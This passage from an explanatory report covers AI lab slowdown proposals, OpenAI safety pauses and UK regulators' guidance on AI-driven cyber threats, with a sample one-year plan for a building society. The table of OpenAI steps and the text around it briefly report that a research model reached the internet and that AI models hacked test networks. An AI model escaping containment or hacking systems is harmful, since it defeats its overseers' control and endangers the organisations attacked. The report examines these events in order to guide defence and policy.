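The company suggested arms-control agreements on medium-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, and thought the leading developers would all have to take part and prove that they had slowed down. But it did not say what level of automation should trigger the slowdown, or how anyone would check for one, given that training runs are much harder to count than missiles.

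Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that the call was genuine and put the chance of a slowdown at zero, partly because he thought Elon Musk would never agree to one. Anthropic had also just filed confidentially to go public, and a company going public benefits if investors think its technology is extraordinarily powerful. Giansiracusa's forecast was wrong in one sense, since OpenAI slowed down by itself two months later. However, neither company stopped, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August, and nobody has yet agreed on the coordinated slowdown that Anthropic wanted.

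OpenAI's 30 November proposal for shared limits on AI capability has a similar gap. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but that the company did not specify the threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass.

### Planned ahead or forced by events

| Step | What prompted it | Ahead of the danger? |
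|---|---|---|
| OpenAI plans for High cyber capability, December 2025 | Rising test scores | Yes, by about two months |
| Anthropic calls for the option to slow down, June | Its own growing use of AI in research | Yes, but without a trigger |
| OpenAI pauses access to a long-running model, July | Failures during internal use | No |
| OpenAI delays Astra, August | Tests before release | Partly, as safeguards were unfinished |
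| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning, August | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's results | Mostly no |
| OpenAI pauses training and testing, September | A research model reached the internet | No |
| OpenAI describes automatic stops and the 35-second halt, November | The summer's incidents | No for those incidents, yes for later models |

Most of the early steps were easy, such as adopting an assumption or publishing a proposal. The main exception is OpenAI's delay of Astra, and in that case the company had set a written threshold years before. This is modest evidence that thresholds work. A company under competitive pressure may find it easier to accept an expensive delay if it has already promised one.

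OpenAI also learned things from the incidents that it might not have learned from planning. It had a framework, tests and monitoring before July, but it worried mainly about what customers might do with a released model. A framework for planning a year ahead would need thresholds for how well a company can contain its own research models, as well as for what those models can do.

### A one-year plan for everyone else

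Companies that only use AI, or might be attacked with it, have received much less specific guidance. According to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, the NCSC's December warning gave no new advice, but the agency wanted companies to follow existing advice faster. Each company therefore has to work out for itself what "faster" means for its budget and contracts.

Take an invented building society with 400 staff that is writing its plan for 2027 this December.

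| | Ordinary plan | Plan for next year's AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | All urgent updates within 14 days | Internet-facing systems within a day by mid-March |
| Suppliers | Review security when a contract is renewed | Ask every important supplier now how fast it patches |
| AI services | Assume they will be available | Practise two weeks without them |
| Staff | An engineer on call at weekends | Somebody able to install updates at any hour |
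| Board | One cyber review a year | Reviews in January, March, June and September, and after any major AI test result |

The March deadline is based on the earlier estimate that a downloadable model could match GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability between mid-March and mid-June. The society probably cannot speed up all its patching by then, so it starts with the systems that outsiders can reach.

Supplier contracts may take longer to change than software. If the society's web host has two years left on a contract that allows 14 days for urgent updates, the society can offer to pay for faster service, put its own protection in front of the site, or accept the risk until the contract ends. It should also ask whether the host receives fixes before the public does, as the largest web hosts did with PHP.

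The society also needs a fallback because AI services can become unavailable without an attack. In June, the American government's order left Anthropic's customers without Fable 5 for 18 days. OpenAI warned before releasing Astra that its new safety checks might sometimes stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Customers using ChatGPT may be able to review the task and let it continue, but a task that runs through a company's own software stops. If an AI agent that processes mortgage applications stops overnight, somebody has to notice in the morning and know how to do the work by hand. A second AI supplier helps only if it does not run in the same data centres as the first.

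Staffing is probably the most expensive change. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes four or five full-time staff, before allowing for holidays and illness. A small company would do better to share a night team through a security firm. But if many companies sign up with the same firm, they will all need its help on the same night.

Some of the work is overdue maintenance. In *Cyber chief*, published in November, the NCSC warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed. Automatic updates cannot help a machine whose manufacturer stopped making them in 2019, so the building society needs money to replace it. In April, the ministers also suggested considering cyber insurance, according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. Insurance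 can cover some of the loss, but as the danger grows, insurers can raise the price or narrow the cover at the next renewal.

### The Bank of England's warning

Banks have had the clearest instructions. On 15 May, a month after the ministers' letter, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI, summarised in Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026). They expected financial firms to be able to contain and respond to faster, more disruptive attacks. RegTech Analyst's *Bank, FCA and Treasury set out AI resilience rules* lists the areas where firms should act, including board oversight, spending, suppliers and recovery. The FCA also advised firms to consider automated and AI-based defences that can work as quickly as the attackers. This advice goes beyond the April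 letter because a bank that follows it has to buy or build something new. But the authorities did not set a time limit in hours for patching or recovery.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee wrote in the *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, that AI agents and open-weight models had become more capable since July. It concluded that cyber attacks and operational failures were becoming "a more prominent threat to financial stability". It was also worried that banks increasingly depend on the same technologies and suppliers. A single bank can reasonably switch to a rival cloud company after an attack, but that company may not have room for ten banks at once.

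The committee also considered AI agents that make financial decisions. If many firms' agents react to the same information, they could amplify market swings and cash shortages, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). For example, agents at several investment funds might all sell the same bonds within seconds, pushing the price down and prompting further sales. Faster patching would not help, because no hacker is involved. A fund would need to limit how much its agents can sell and have a person who can stop them.

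Regulators have been slower to use the powers Parliament gave them to oversee *critical third parties*, the outside companies that much of the financial system relies on. In April, Meg Hillier, who chairs the House of Commons Treasury Committee, complained in Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) that the powers were "sitting unused". A Treasury minister expected to make the first decisions on which suppliers to include before the end of the year. New rules on managing cyber risk are further away. In July, UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body, was still expecting a consultation on them, and the final rules will probably not be in place for most of 2027.

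In August more than 100 banks, technology companies and others signed a public letter predicting that AI-driven hacking would become much more frequent within months, SiliconANGLE reports. They urged organisations to give their technology teams AI security tools. Some of the signatories may sell such tools, and signing a letter takes little effort, so the letter is better evidence of what companies expect than of what they have done.

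### Measuring readiness

Surveys of directors are a poor guide to whether companies are ready. Business Quarter's *Boards prioritise technology over cybersecurity preparedness* (2026) describes research from November by CGI, an IT services company, and the Centre for Economics and Business Research. The research found that British boards were putting security technology ahead of staff training and incident preparation. This is plausible, since buying a product is easier than getting directors to spend a day on a disaster exercise. But CGI sells security services and benefits when boards feel unprepared, so the finding needs support from a more neutral source.

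The government's annual Cyber Security Breaches Survey is more reliable because it uses a random sample of businesses and repeats many of its questions. For the 2025 edition, interviewers spoke to about 2,200 businesses in late 2024. Only 27% had a board member responsible for cyber security, and 14% had reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers. Those answers came more than a year before Mythos, so they can only serve as a baseline for judging the April letter's effect.

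Even honest answers can mislead, since a director can truthfully report that the company has an incident plan when the only copy is on a server that an attacker would lock. Surveys also usually cover defences against present threats, so a company could answer every question well and still take nine months to speed up its patching.

Little public evidence shows whether the April letter changed what companies do. The government could compare the number of new Cyber Essentials certificates and Early Warning members before and after the letter. But Cyber Essentials became stricter in the same month, so the number of certificates could fall even if more companies applied.

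Counts of real machines avoid the problem of self-reporting. In the October count, about 15% of internet addresses running PHP used versions too old to receive the emergency fix. The count is worldwide and includes abandoned hobby sites, so it does not measure the readiness of British boards. But a regulator could collect a similar figure from the companies it supervises. After the next emergency update, the Bank of England could ask each large bank how many hours it took to patch all its internet-facing machines, and check the answer against the bank's logs.
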